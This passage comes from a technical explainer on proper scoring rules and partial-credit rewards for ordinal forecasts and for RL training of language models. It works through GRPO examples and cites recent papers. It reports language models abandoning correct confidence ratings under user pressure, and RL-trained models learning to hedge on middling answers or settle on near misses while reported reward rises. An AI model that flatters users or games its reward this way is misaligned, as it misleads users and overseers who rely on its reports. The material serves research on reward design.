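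The modified version in the last row is risky as a grading rule. Galdran designed it to remove the preference for symmetric forecasts like A by averaging the absolute errors at the cuts and squaring the result, but the change makes the score improper. For the contract, reporting honest probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.232, while claiming to be certain of "medium" has one of 0.20, so the score would again reward the hedge that the RPS eliminates.

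The better argument for the RPS is that many decisions depend on a threshold, such as sending every contract of medium risk or above to a lawyer. At each cut, the RPS scores the probability behind one such decision. Wheatcroft advises scoring the bettor's yes-or-no forecast separately, which is in effect what the RPS does at every cut before averaging. A benchmark can publish the Brier score for each cut as well as the average, so that readers interested in one threshold can find its score.

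The log score is easier to defend if the probability of the exact level matters most. It also has a natural unit, the bit. A model that scores 0.1 bits better on average put about 7% more probability on what happened, as measured by the geometric mean. All three scores reward the same honest answer, so reporting two of them doesn't create conflicting incentives, as reporting both absolute and squared error can.

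### Winning a contest takes a different strategy

A proper score rewards honesty when the forecaster wants the best expected score, but a forecaster who wants to finish first on a leaderboard can do better by misstating her probability. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she considers 80% likely.

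This happened in a 2017 competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

Numeric answers have the same problem. Suppose three forecasters know that a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the tie. If one says 0.499 instead, that forecaster wins almost half the time, even though 0.499 is a slightly worse answer.

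Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best strategy, so they choose the winner by lottery. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organizer adds 1/n times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average score of the others. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, with higher being better, which rules out the log score.

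When the two forecasters above are scored by one minus the Brier score, the first has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. But skill barely affects who wins. With many independent events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty is still the best strategy if the forecasters also treat the events as independent.

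A long ordinary contest doesn't always have the same effect, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one forecaster knows the real chances and the others know nothing, so they say 50% every time. Suppose the likelier outcome of each event has a 90% chance. If the expert says 90%, she loses to the others when the less likely outcome happens in more than 30% of events. If she says 70%, she loses only when it happens in more than 40%. The moderate forecasts have a worse expected score but make her more likely to win, and adding more events doesn't remove this advantage.

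Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be roughly honest if they are closely matched and sufficiently unsure about each other's forecasts and the results. They expect larger groups of good forecasters to exaggerate, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest, among other things, revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest. AI developers who submit several versions of a model to a public leaderboard face the same incentives, even if the models have no information about the ranking.

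### Stated probabilities and what a model does

A proper score can't ensure that a model states honest probabilities, or that it has one stable belief to report. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the probabilities can move. The researchers took 770 claims from U.S. government climate assessments. Experts had rated their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The researchers asked 19 models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters to give the rating, and graded the models with exact-match accuracy and the RPS.

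The researchers read off the probability that each model assigned to the answer letters A to D, instead of having it write out percentages, and rescaled the four to add up to 1. They tested 16 conditions, combining four amounts of evidence with four kinds of user. One user was neutral, one stated a wrong rating as a belief, one questioned the right rating, and one cited researchers who supposedly disagreed with the right rating. The wrong rating was always at the end of the scale further from the truth.

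When given only the claim, Mistral-7B chose the right rating 52.9% of the time for the neutral user and 4.3% of the time for the user who cited researchers. More evidence helped some models resist that user's influence, but not others. The table shows accuracy when the user cited researchers.

| Evidence in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 26.9% |
| Plus a summary of the evidence | 38.1% | 16.6% |
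| Plus research gaps | 35.8% | 11.7% |
| Plus the experts' account of their confidence | 58.6% | 47.3% |

Gemma-3-12B's RPS also got worse in the second and third rows, which means that the model not only gave more wrong answers but also moved its probabilities further from the right rating, which accuracy alone couldn't have shown. The design contributed to this shift because the user always argued for a rating at one end of the scale.

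Some models' probabilities were also a poor guide to how often they were right. Koneru and colleagues measured how widely each model spread its probability over the levels. Qwen2.5-32B's average spread never rose above 0.093, about the same as a forecast of 90% on one level and 10% on its neighbour. Yet its accuracy was 36% when the user cited researchers and the prompt contained just the claim. The RPS penalizes such overconfidence, but nobody had trained these models on it or told them about it.

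The scores also need a baseline. Experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so always answering "high" would be right 53.9% of the time. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% with both the neutral user and the one who cited researchers. Its score may have stayed the same under pressure only because it gave nearly the same answer to every claim. Koneru and colleagues don't divide the RPS by K − 1. On their scale, a model that gave "high" a probability of 100% for every claim would score 0.48, and one that always used the overall share of each rating as its probabilities would score 0.37. A model therefore has to score below 0.37 to show that it can tell the claims apart.

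Probabilities taken from answer letters may also differ from the percentages a model would write if asked, and a benchmark's documentation should state which it grades. To check whether written percentages match a model's behaviour, a team can give it the same questions again with partial credit for declining to answer. A model that writes 80% for its answer should answer when declining earns 75% of the marks and decline when declining earns 90%. If it answers both times or declines both times, its choices don't match the probability it wrote, even if its RPS is good.

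## Using partial credit as a training reward

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe reinforcement learning as a loop of sampling answers, grading them and adjusting the model to favour the better ones. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times and the algorithm compares the answers with each other:

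advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

### How a hedge becomes a habit

Suppose a training set contains thousands of contracts that the model can't tell apart. As in the earlier example, 40% are low-risk, 20% medium and 40% high, and an answer one level off earns half marks. The model's expected reward is then

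0.5 × p(low) + 0.6 × p(medium) + 0.5 × p(high)

where p is the probability that the model gives each answer, and the numbers are the average marks worked out earlier. The formula is linear in these probabilities. Moving one percentage point from "low" to "medium" adds 0.001 to the expected reward, whether the model already says "medium" 20% or 98% of the time, so the reward never favours stopping short of 100%. A model that gave each answer as often as it was true would earn 0.52, while one that always said "medium" would earn 0.60. The model doesn't have to work this out, because averaging the rewards over thousands of contracts does it.

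The same argument applies to any rule that grades single answers. All-or-nothing rewards also concentrate the model's probability, but on the answer most likely to be right. *SanSi* (2026) concludes that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability", and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that models trained this way can put most of their probability on single outputs. Rewards for stated probabilities, which the next section covers, don't have this effect.

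Many training setups also penalize the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal result is each starting probability multiplied by e^(average reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. *Ranking-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight of 0.01. At that weight, a model that starts by answering "medium" 20% of the time would end up doing so 99.98% of the time. At a weight of 0.1, it would stop at about 40%. These figures are only a guide to GRPO, which rescales the rewards, but they show that a weak penalty barely slows the concentration on "medium".

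*MENLO* (2025) uses half marks like these to train models that rate how native-like a text sounds. A rating earns 1 if it matches the human grade and 0.5 if it is one grade off. The model rates two texts at a time and earns another point for getting their order right, including ties. A model that gives both texts the same middling grade loses that point unless they are tied, which partly offsets the incentive to choose middling grades.

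### What partial credit adds

If every answer in a group is wrong, an all-or-nothing reward gives each one zero. No answer differs from the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that 18.34% of groups of eight in its own training earned only zeros.

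Partial credit lets the algorithm learn from differences between wrong answers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, calculate how much information an all-or-nothing reward discards. They split an image request into K yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the picture contains a red cup, and take the number an image meets as its true quality. A graded reward pays the share of requirements met, so it puts every pair of unequal images in the right order. An all-or-nothing reward does so only when one image of the pair is perfect. The share of unequal pairs that it orders correctly is

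2q(1 − q) / (1 − Σ qₖ²)

Here qₖ is the probability that an image meets exactly k requirements, and q is the probability that it meets all of them. Suppose there are four requirements, and the chances of meeting none, one, two, three or four are 10%, 20%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The all-or-nothing reward then ranks 0.18/0.76, or about 24%, of the pairs of images that meet different numbers of requirements, and leaves the rest tied.

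The graded reward's perfect result follows from assuming that quality is the number of requirements met and that the grader never miscounts. Liu and colleagues also trained two image generators with each kind of reward and tested them on GenEval, which checks for the right objects, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 3.5's score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 0.77 with the graded one. FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.68 to 0.70 and 0.79, respectively. The two rewards came from separately trained graders, and the one that gave partial credit was slightly better at judging images (0.684 against 0.672 on a benchmark for such graders), so some of the extra gain may come from its better judgement.

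For numeric answers, the gain depends on how many wrong answers are close. *CADENCE* (2026) adds credit for closeness on maths problems, using the formula 1/(1 + relative error). Only about 12% of wrong answers earned more than 0.1, so the share of answers with a reward rose from about 49% to 55%. The formula also gives uninformative answers a lot of credit. For any true value of 1 or more, an answer of zero has a relative error of 100% and gets a closeness score of 0.5.

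### A reward for a known near miss

Clay and colleagues built a graded reward for a single competition problem, finding the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two lines, which contain 67 and 51 of these pairs. The lines cross at the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A solver who forgets to subtract the shared point gets 118.

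The reward is 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0.6 for 118. For any other answer, a language model checks the reasoning for five steps, which add 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 to the reward. These add up to 0.6, so no wrong answer can score higher than 0.6. The later steps get more credit because a model trained with equal credit for each step might learn to complete three steps and stop.

The researchers started from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one they had trained on the correct solution, and one they had trained to avoid it. The table shows how often each version gave the right answer.

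| Starting model | Before | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The graded reward made a large difference to the original model and almost none to the model that already knew the solution. The model in the last row never gave the right answer, yet its average reward under the graded rule rose to about 0.6, the most a wrong answer can earn. Clay and colleagues see this as evidence that the model relearned the intermediate steps. Even so, a developer who saw only the average reward would have thought training was going well.

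The special rule for 118 may not have been necessary. A solver who gets 118 has normally completed the first four steps, which are worth 0.35, so correcting the last mistake would have added 0.65 without the rule, compared with only 0.4 with it. The experiment didn't test the credit for steps and the near-miss credit separately, and it is hard to write rules for the typical mistakes in thousands of problems.

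In another test, where only an exact answer would do, the better reward depended on how often the model succeeded at the start. The model had to produce a 68-character film quote, and the graded reward fell in proportion to the number of characters that needed changing, so one wrong character lowered the reward by only about 0.015. Qwen3-1.7B started out producing the quote 0.5% of the time. The graded reward raised this to 48.8%, and the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 10.0%. But when the researchers first trained the same model to produce the quote 14% of the time, the all-or-nothing reward worked better. Qwen3-8B never produced the quote at the start and didn't learn it under either reward.

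### A reward with a tolerance

Hao and colleagues train models to estimate quantities such as a person's age from a photograph. Their reward combines distance credit with a tolerance band:

reward = (1 − error/(2 × tolerance))² inside the band, and 0 outside

An exact answer earns 1, an answer halfway to the edge of the tolerance band earns 0.56, and one at the edge earns 0.25. Because the reward falls fastest near the true value, it discourages compromise more than a plain band does. Suppose the tolerance is ten years and a face is equally likely to be 30 or 42 years old. A plain band would give 36 full marks in both cases. Under this reward, 36 earns 0.49 on average, while 30 earns 0.50. The best answers are 32 and 40, which average 0.53 because each is close to one possible age and just within the band of the other. The sudden drop at the edge therefore still rewards moving an answer slightly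 toward the other possible age. The chart-reading reward in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* has the opposite shape, with a gentle slope for small errors, so it penalizes a compromise between two nearby values less.

Training with this reward alone reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's average error from 6.95 to 4.34 years. Ordinary training on correct answers reduced it to 5.51. On a counting task, the two methods tied at 67.0% accuracy. Hao and colleagues didn't try an all-or-nothing reward, so it isn't clear how much the partial credit contributed.

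A tolerance also brings back the problem of groups in which every answer scores zero, since any answer outside the band scores zero. In a second stage of training, which also rewarded ranking several photographs by age, the researchers sometimes replaced two low-scoring answers in a batch with correct or high-scoring ones. This reduced the error from 4.17 to 4.02 years.

### How partial credit can hold a model back

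Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that partial credit can slow learning even when a fully correct answer always pays best. In their simplified model, each answer has a raw score that determines its probability. Training changes that score at a rate equal to

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

A common answer with a middling reward can therefore gain much faster than a rare answer with a high one. Suppose a model gives the best answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 19% of the time, and the remaining 80% is spread evenly over eighty bad answers. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, as in one of the paper's simulations. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.152 − 0.80 = −0.638, so:

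- the best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.638 = 0.016
- the mediocre answer's score rises at a rate of 0.19 × 1.438 = 0.273

The mediocre answer's score rises about 17 times as fast as the best answer's. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first. Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then only 0.2 above the average and the model hardly ever gives it, so learning almost stops. If the mediocre answer had earned −1, only the best answer would have been above average, and it would have become more likely from the start.

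Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exactly calculated updates and answers that have nothing in common. It still predicts when partial credit should cause trouble, and they tested that prediction on a real language model.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO on prompts with two added instructions, such as "the response must start with a verb". One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 only if the response followed both. When the model initially followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

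With some pairs of unequal difficulty, however, the model learned both instructions quickly under partial credit, even in cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Initial success rates can therefore warn of a problem but don't reliably predict it. Equal credit may be part of the problem, since it gives the same reward for following only the easy instruction as for following only the hard one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that weights can set different priorities, but the designer then has to decide how much success on one requirement makes up for failure on another.

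### From separate instructions to near misses on a scale

The experiment gave partial credit for separate requirements. A response that follows one instruction can score higher by also following the other. Partial credit can slow the model's learning or leave it stuck following only one instruction, but following both always earns the highest reward.

The theory requires only a common answer with a middling reward, so it also applies to near misses on questions with a definite, knowable answer, such as 118 instead of 117. The harm a near miss does should depend on how closely it resembles the right answer. Shang and colleagues show that, in their model, the pull towards a mediocre answer doesn't necessarily block a better one with similar features, but opposing features make the delay worse. The solutions that lead to 118 and 117 share nearly all their steps, which may be why Clay and colleagues'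 original model didn't get stuck at 0.6, though nobody has tested that explanation.

The contracts are different because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine the right level. Near-miss credit gives "medium" the highest average reward, so longer training strengthens the habit of answering "medium" instead of eventually correcting it. Shang and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover this case. Before adding near-miss credit, a designer should ask whether a better solver could find the exact answer from the information in the prompt. If it could, the main risk is that training stalls, but otherwise the answer with the highest average reward may be wrong.

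### Starting graded and switching to strict

Partial credit is most useful when a model almost never succeeds, and a strict reward is safer once it sometimes does, so a developer can start with partial credit and then switch to a strict reward. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by their coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen solutions before. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

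Rewarding only full solutions produced no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched back to rewarding only full solutions. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate jumped, and the model eventually solved nearly every puzzle.

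Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.1%, a typical step would contain at most one or two successes, which makes the long wait understandable. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed with this method rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

The timing of the switch matters even more if partial credit has taught the model to hedge. Strict grading would stop "medium" from being the best answer for the contracts. But if the model already says "medium" 99.9% of the time, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain nothing else. All eight answers then get the same mark, whatever the correct answer is, so the strict reward can't favor one over another. It is safer to switch while the model still gives varied answers and some groups contain a full success. At a 1% success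 rate, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one full success, and at 5% more than half do.

### Capping the near-miss reward

Lowering the reward for near misses makes full success relatively more valuable. On the contracts, "medium" stops being the best answer once a near miss earns less than a third of full credit. Shang and colleagues' analysis suggests that stalls are less likely if the near-miss reward is below the model's average reward at the start of training, because answers that score below the average generally don't become more probable. This is impossible if the model's average reward starts at zero, which is when partial credit is most needed.

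GRPO can also undo a cap, because it divides by the spread of the rewards in a group. If seven answers get 0 and one near miss gets 0.1, the near miss has an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it had got 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this effect for small extra rewards given to AI agents and calls it "bounded returns, unbounded advantages". A cap makes more difference when the group contains a right answer. In a group with one right answer, one near miss and six answers that get 0, the near miss is above the group's average if its reward is 0.5 but below it if its reward is 0.1.

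*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) lets wrong answers keep a quarter of the credit for their intermediate work. This preserves some training signal when every answer in the group is wrong, though the paper warns that later rescaling may change the order of the total rewards. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) is stricter, capping the credit for failed attempts and giving it only if another attempt in the group succeeded. A near miss therefore never ranks first just because every attempt failed, but the model again learns nothing from such groups.

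Another approach, proposed by Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *CoRPO*, changes the average that GRPO subtracts from each reward, because a wrong answer can get a positive advantage just by scoring higher than worse ones. If three near misses score 0.6 and five other answers score 0, the average is 0.225, and each near miss is 0.375 above it. Their method never subtracts less than the lowest reward that counts as correct. If that reward is 1, the near misses get −0.4 and the rest get −1. In their tests, models trained this way on coding did better on maths than models trained with GRPO, and those trained this way on maths did better on coding.

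This floor doesn't remove a hedge. If the threshold for the contracts is 1, "medium" has an average advantage of −0.4 and the other two answers each have −0.5. Training pushes "medium" down less than the others, so its share of the answers still grows.

### Watching the full-marks rate

As with half marks for getting the direction right, the average reward doesn't show how many answers are fully right, so developers should plot that share separately. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

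If the average rises but the full-marks rate stays flat, the model may still be learning intermediate steps, or it may have settled on near misses. Counting how often it gives each answer helps to distinguish the two. A growing share of "medium", or of 118, is a reason to lower the near-miss reward or switch to strict grading while the model still gives other answers.

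## Training with scores for whole distributions

A developer can also avoid rewarding "medium" by grading the model's whole belief about a contract instead of a single level. The model can write out a probability for each level, which a program grades with a proper score. Or the model can answer the same question many times, and the program scores the answers together as a distribution.

### One answer and one confidence

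The simplest form of the first design asks for an answer and the probability that it is right. Damani and colleagues train on

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer that is 60% likely to be right gets 0.36 on average, and one that is 30% likely gets 0.09. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a perfect Brier score, but its expected reward is 0.

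The proof needs a score with a limited penalty. If the logarithmic score (in natural logarithms) replaces the Brier score, an answer that is 50% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The absurd answer still earns zero, so a model would gain by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer was less than about 65% likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that many questions had no certain answer. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model had 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37, meaning its stated confidence differed from its share of right answers by an average of 37 percentage points. With the combined reward, it had 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On six unfamiliar datasets, the combined reward gave a calibration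 error of 0.21, which is still large but much better than the 0.46 with the plain reward.

### Additions that break the guarantee

The guarantee also depends on the first term being an exact match. On the contracts, "low" is 40% likely and earns 0.4² = 0.16, while "medium" is 20% likely and earns 0.2² = 0.04. If a designer gives half marks for a near miss and leaves the confidence term alone, "low" earns 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26 and "medium" earns 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44, so hedging with "medium" again scores higher, even when the stated confidence is honest.

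Asking for all three probabilities doesn't help if the near-miss credit stays. Suppose the reward is one minus the RPS, plus a grade for whichever level has the highest stated probability, with half marks for a near miss. The honest forecast of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.76 + 0.50 = 1.26. A forecast with slightly more than a third on "medium" and the rest split evenly has an expected reward of about 0.756 + 0.60 = 1.356. The second forecast loses about 0.004 on the proper score but gains 0.1 in partial credit.

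Penalties for badly formatted replies are safer. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, adds such a penalty to a strictly proper score and proves that the best forecast stays the same. The penalty is zero for any correctly formatted reply, whatever probability it contains.

The training algorithm can favour overconfident answers even when the reward is sound. GRPO, as described earlier, divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one reply says 90% while another says 100%. The 90% reply has the better average Brier score (0.09 against 0.10, where lower is better), because it does slightly worse when the event happens and much better when it doesn't. In a group of two, though, dividing by the spread gives the better-scoring reply +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between them. The 100% reply scores better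 nine times out of ten, so training favours it, just as trying to win a contest gives a forecaster an incentive to exaggerate.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, 7.9% did. But some of that version's replies switched between English and Chinese or broke into gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for such text.

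### Forecasting the speed of GPU programs

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Developers who use AI to search for faster kernels have to compile and time every candidate. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that this took about 20 seconds for one type of kernel and two and a half minutes for another. They trained a language model to forecast the result instead. The model reads a reference kernel and a candidate, then gives a probability for each of eight ordered levels of relative speed, from at least four times slower to more than four times faster.

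They started from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and compared three rewards. The first gave 1 point if the level with the highest probability was right. The second added one minus the Brier score of all eight probabilities, and the third added one minus the CRPS, which for eight levels is the RPS. With either addition, an honest forecast earns the highest expected reward, because the point for an exact match also favours giving the most likely level the highest probability.

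The test set contained 480 kernels from six tasks. The table gives three results for each version.

| Reward | Calibration error | Forecast error | Speedup recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.441 | **0.643** | 82.9% |
| Right level | 0.410 | 0.761 | 81.6% |
| Right level + CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 | 81.8% |
| Right level + Brier | **0.335** | 0.773 | **84.9%** |

"Speedup recovered" measures how useful the forecasts are in a search for fast kernels. The researchers ranked the candidates by forecast speed, took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and compared the fastest kernel in each group with the fastest overall. The figure is the average over the five cut-offs.

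Adding the Brier score produced the best calibration and the best ranking, but the model's confidence in its top level was still off by an average of 34 percentage points. The model trained only on the right level often made large errors when its confidence was high. After Brier training, errors fell almost steadily as confidence rose, which made confidence a better guide to which forecasts to trust.

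Forecast error got worse under all three rewards. This error is the average distance between the measured speedup and the typical speedup of the level given the highest probability. It therefore scores the mode of the forecast, although the median minimizes expected absolute error. All three rewards include a point for naming the likeliest level, which may have made this mismatch worse. Scoring the median of the stated probabilities would be a fairer test.

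Khan and colleagues also used the Brier-trained model in a live search. The model ranked four times as many candidates as usual, and the search measured only the top quarter on the GPU. With the same number of measurements, this search found faster kernels than an ordinary one on three tasks, about equal ones on a fourth, and kernels 5% and 7% slower on the other two. The ordinary search had no forecaster, so the comparison doesn't show how much the Brier reward contributed.

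### Why did the order-aware score do worse?

Khan and colleagues expected the CRPS to give the better ranking because it takes the order of the levels into account, but they found the opposite.

Chance could explain part of the difference between the two trained models. They trained one model per reward, for 20 steps of 64 forecasts each, so each model learned from at most 1,280 forecasts. The untrained model's speedup recovered had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across three repeats of the same test, larger than the 3.1-point gap between the trained models. The difference in calibration is much larger than that kind of noise, but a second training run might still have given a different result.

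The calibration measure also suits the Brier score because both ignore the order of the levels. The measure uses only the probability of the top level and whether that exact level was right. Galdran's test used quadratic weighted kappa, which favoured the RPS because both take order into account.

A third explanation is that the CRPS term was too small to matter. Suppose a forecast puts 60% on the right level and 40% on the next one. Its Brier penalty, on the scale used here, is 0.16. Its CRPS penalty is 0.16/7, or 0.023, because the forecast is wrong at only one of the seven cuts. Such forecasts were probably common, since the model was prompted to put most of its probability on one or two neighbouring levels. That penalty is small next to the full point for the right level, so training with it should give much the same model as training on the right level alone. Those two rows of the table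 are nearly identical, but the CRPS-trained model wrote longer reasoning than before, while the other two wrote less. Training again with the CRPS term multiplied by seven would test this explanation directly.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that proper scores with the same best answer can train different forecasters. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news, once with each of five proper scores. The Brier-trained and log-trained models were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653, but the log-trained model had a lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.057. Another of the five scores changes mainly for forecasts near 50%. Only about 27% of the events in the training set happened, so many good forecasts should lie where that score is almost flat. Training with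 it reduced the calibration error only from 0.110 to 0.095.

Most of these comparisons also used one training run per score. The RPS equals the Brier score when there are only two outcomes, so these comparisons can't show which is better for ordered levels. A designer who wants the order of the levels to count has no strong reason yet to give up the RPS, but should check how large its differences are relative to the rest of the reward.

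### Several answers, each with a confidence

Nobody can list every possible answer to an open question in advance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* has the model name a fixed number of different answers, usually three, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty of the confidences. Fixing the number removes the incentive to write longer lists, and the best reply gives the three most likely answers with their real probabilities.

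On a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a model trained this way found more of them than a model trained to give one answer and then sampled three times (0.77 against 0.65 on the paper's measure). It also used 510 tokens instead of 1,378, since it didn't have to start its reasoning over for each answer. But its first diagnosis was right in 43% of cases, against 55% for the single-answer model. This may be partly because the reward gives nothing extra for putting the best diagnosis first. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

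The confidences were less reliable on the questions with missing paragraphs. The model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, yet their confidences tended to add up to 100%. Its top answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The Brier term would have given lower totals a higher reward, but a proper score can only reinforce honest forecasts that the model sometimes makes, and this model didn't explore enough to overcome its strong tendency toward 100%.

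### Why squared error squeezes the samples together

Writing out probabilities is awkward when the answer is a number with thousands of possible values. The second design avoids this by using the spread of repeated answers as the distribution.

Most numeric rewards discourage a model from sampling answers in line with its belief. Suppose a model does this on the software-project question, answering 10 hours 40% of the time, 20 hours 30% and 100 hours 30%. Under squared error, its average penalty is the sum of the variance of the truth, which is 1,560 and unavoidable, and the average squared distance of its own answers from the mean of 40 hours, which is also 1,560. By always answering 40, the model removes the second part and halves the penalty. The reward penalizes any variation between samples, even when the model is right to be unsure.

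*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) replaces squared error with a Distribution-Aware Reward. The researchers sample 12 answers per question and score the set with the negative CRPS, using the sample formula described earlier with self-pairs included. Each answer also needs its own reward, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of individual answers. That reward is the answer's leave-one-out credit, which is the score of the full set minus the score of the set without that answer.

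In their example, the three samples are 3, 4 and 8, and the truth is 5. The average distance from the truth is 2, and half the average distance between samples is 1.11, so the set scores −0.89.

| Answer | Squared-error reward | Set score without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

Squared error ranks the answer 8 last, but the new reward gives it as much credit as 4 because it is the only answer above the truth, and without it the set would skew low. The answer 3 gets little credit because the set already has 4 below the truth. GRPO compares each answer's credit with the average of 0.28, so training makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely.

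### What the samples looked like after training

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the run time of GPU kernels, the memory use of Python programs and three chemical properties of molecules. At test time they averaged 32 samples for each prediction. The table compares their reward with squared error and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the correct number.

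| Measure | Fine-tuning | Squared error | CRPS over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel run time, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Program memory, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
| Kernel run time, mean absolute error (ms) | 0.013 | 0.012 | **0.011** |
| Solubility, typical error | 0.881 | 0.878 | **0.871** |
| Hydration energy, typical error | 2.755 | 2.561 | **2.360** |
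| Lipophilicity, typical error | 0.820 | 0.822 | **0.776** |
| 90% coverage error, all five tasks | 0.15 | 0.42 | **0.03** |

"Typical error" is the root mean squared error. The difference for solubility could be due to chance. Single predictions can improve because the errors of samples above and below the true value partly cancel when the samples are averaged. Adding a variance bonus to the squared-error reward didn't have the same effect, and the rank correlation for kernels was 0.59.

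The coverage error is the gap between 90% and the share of true values that fell inside the model's 90% ranges. Park and colleagues measured it after adjusting the width of every method's ranges to match its past errors. The small error of 0.03 therefore shows that the samples were a good guide to which predictions were doubtful, but not that the ranges were the right width before the adjustment.

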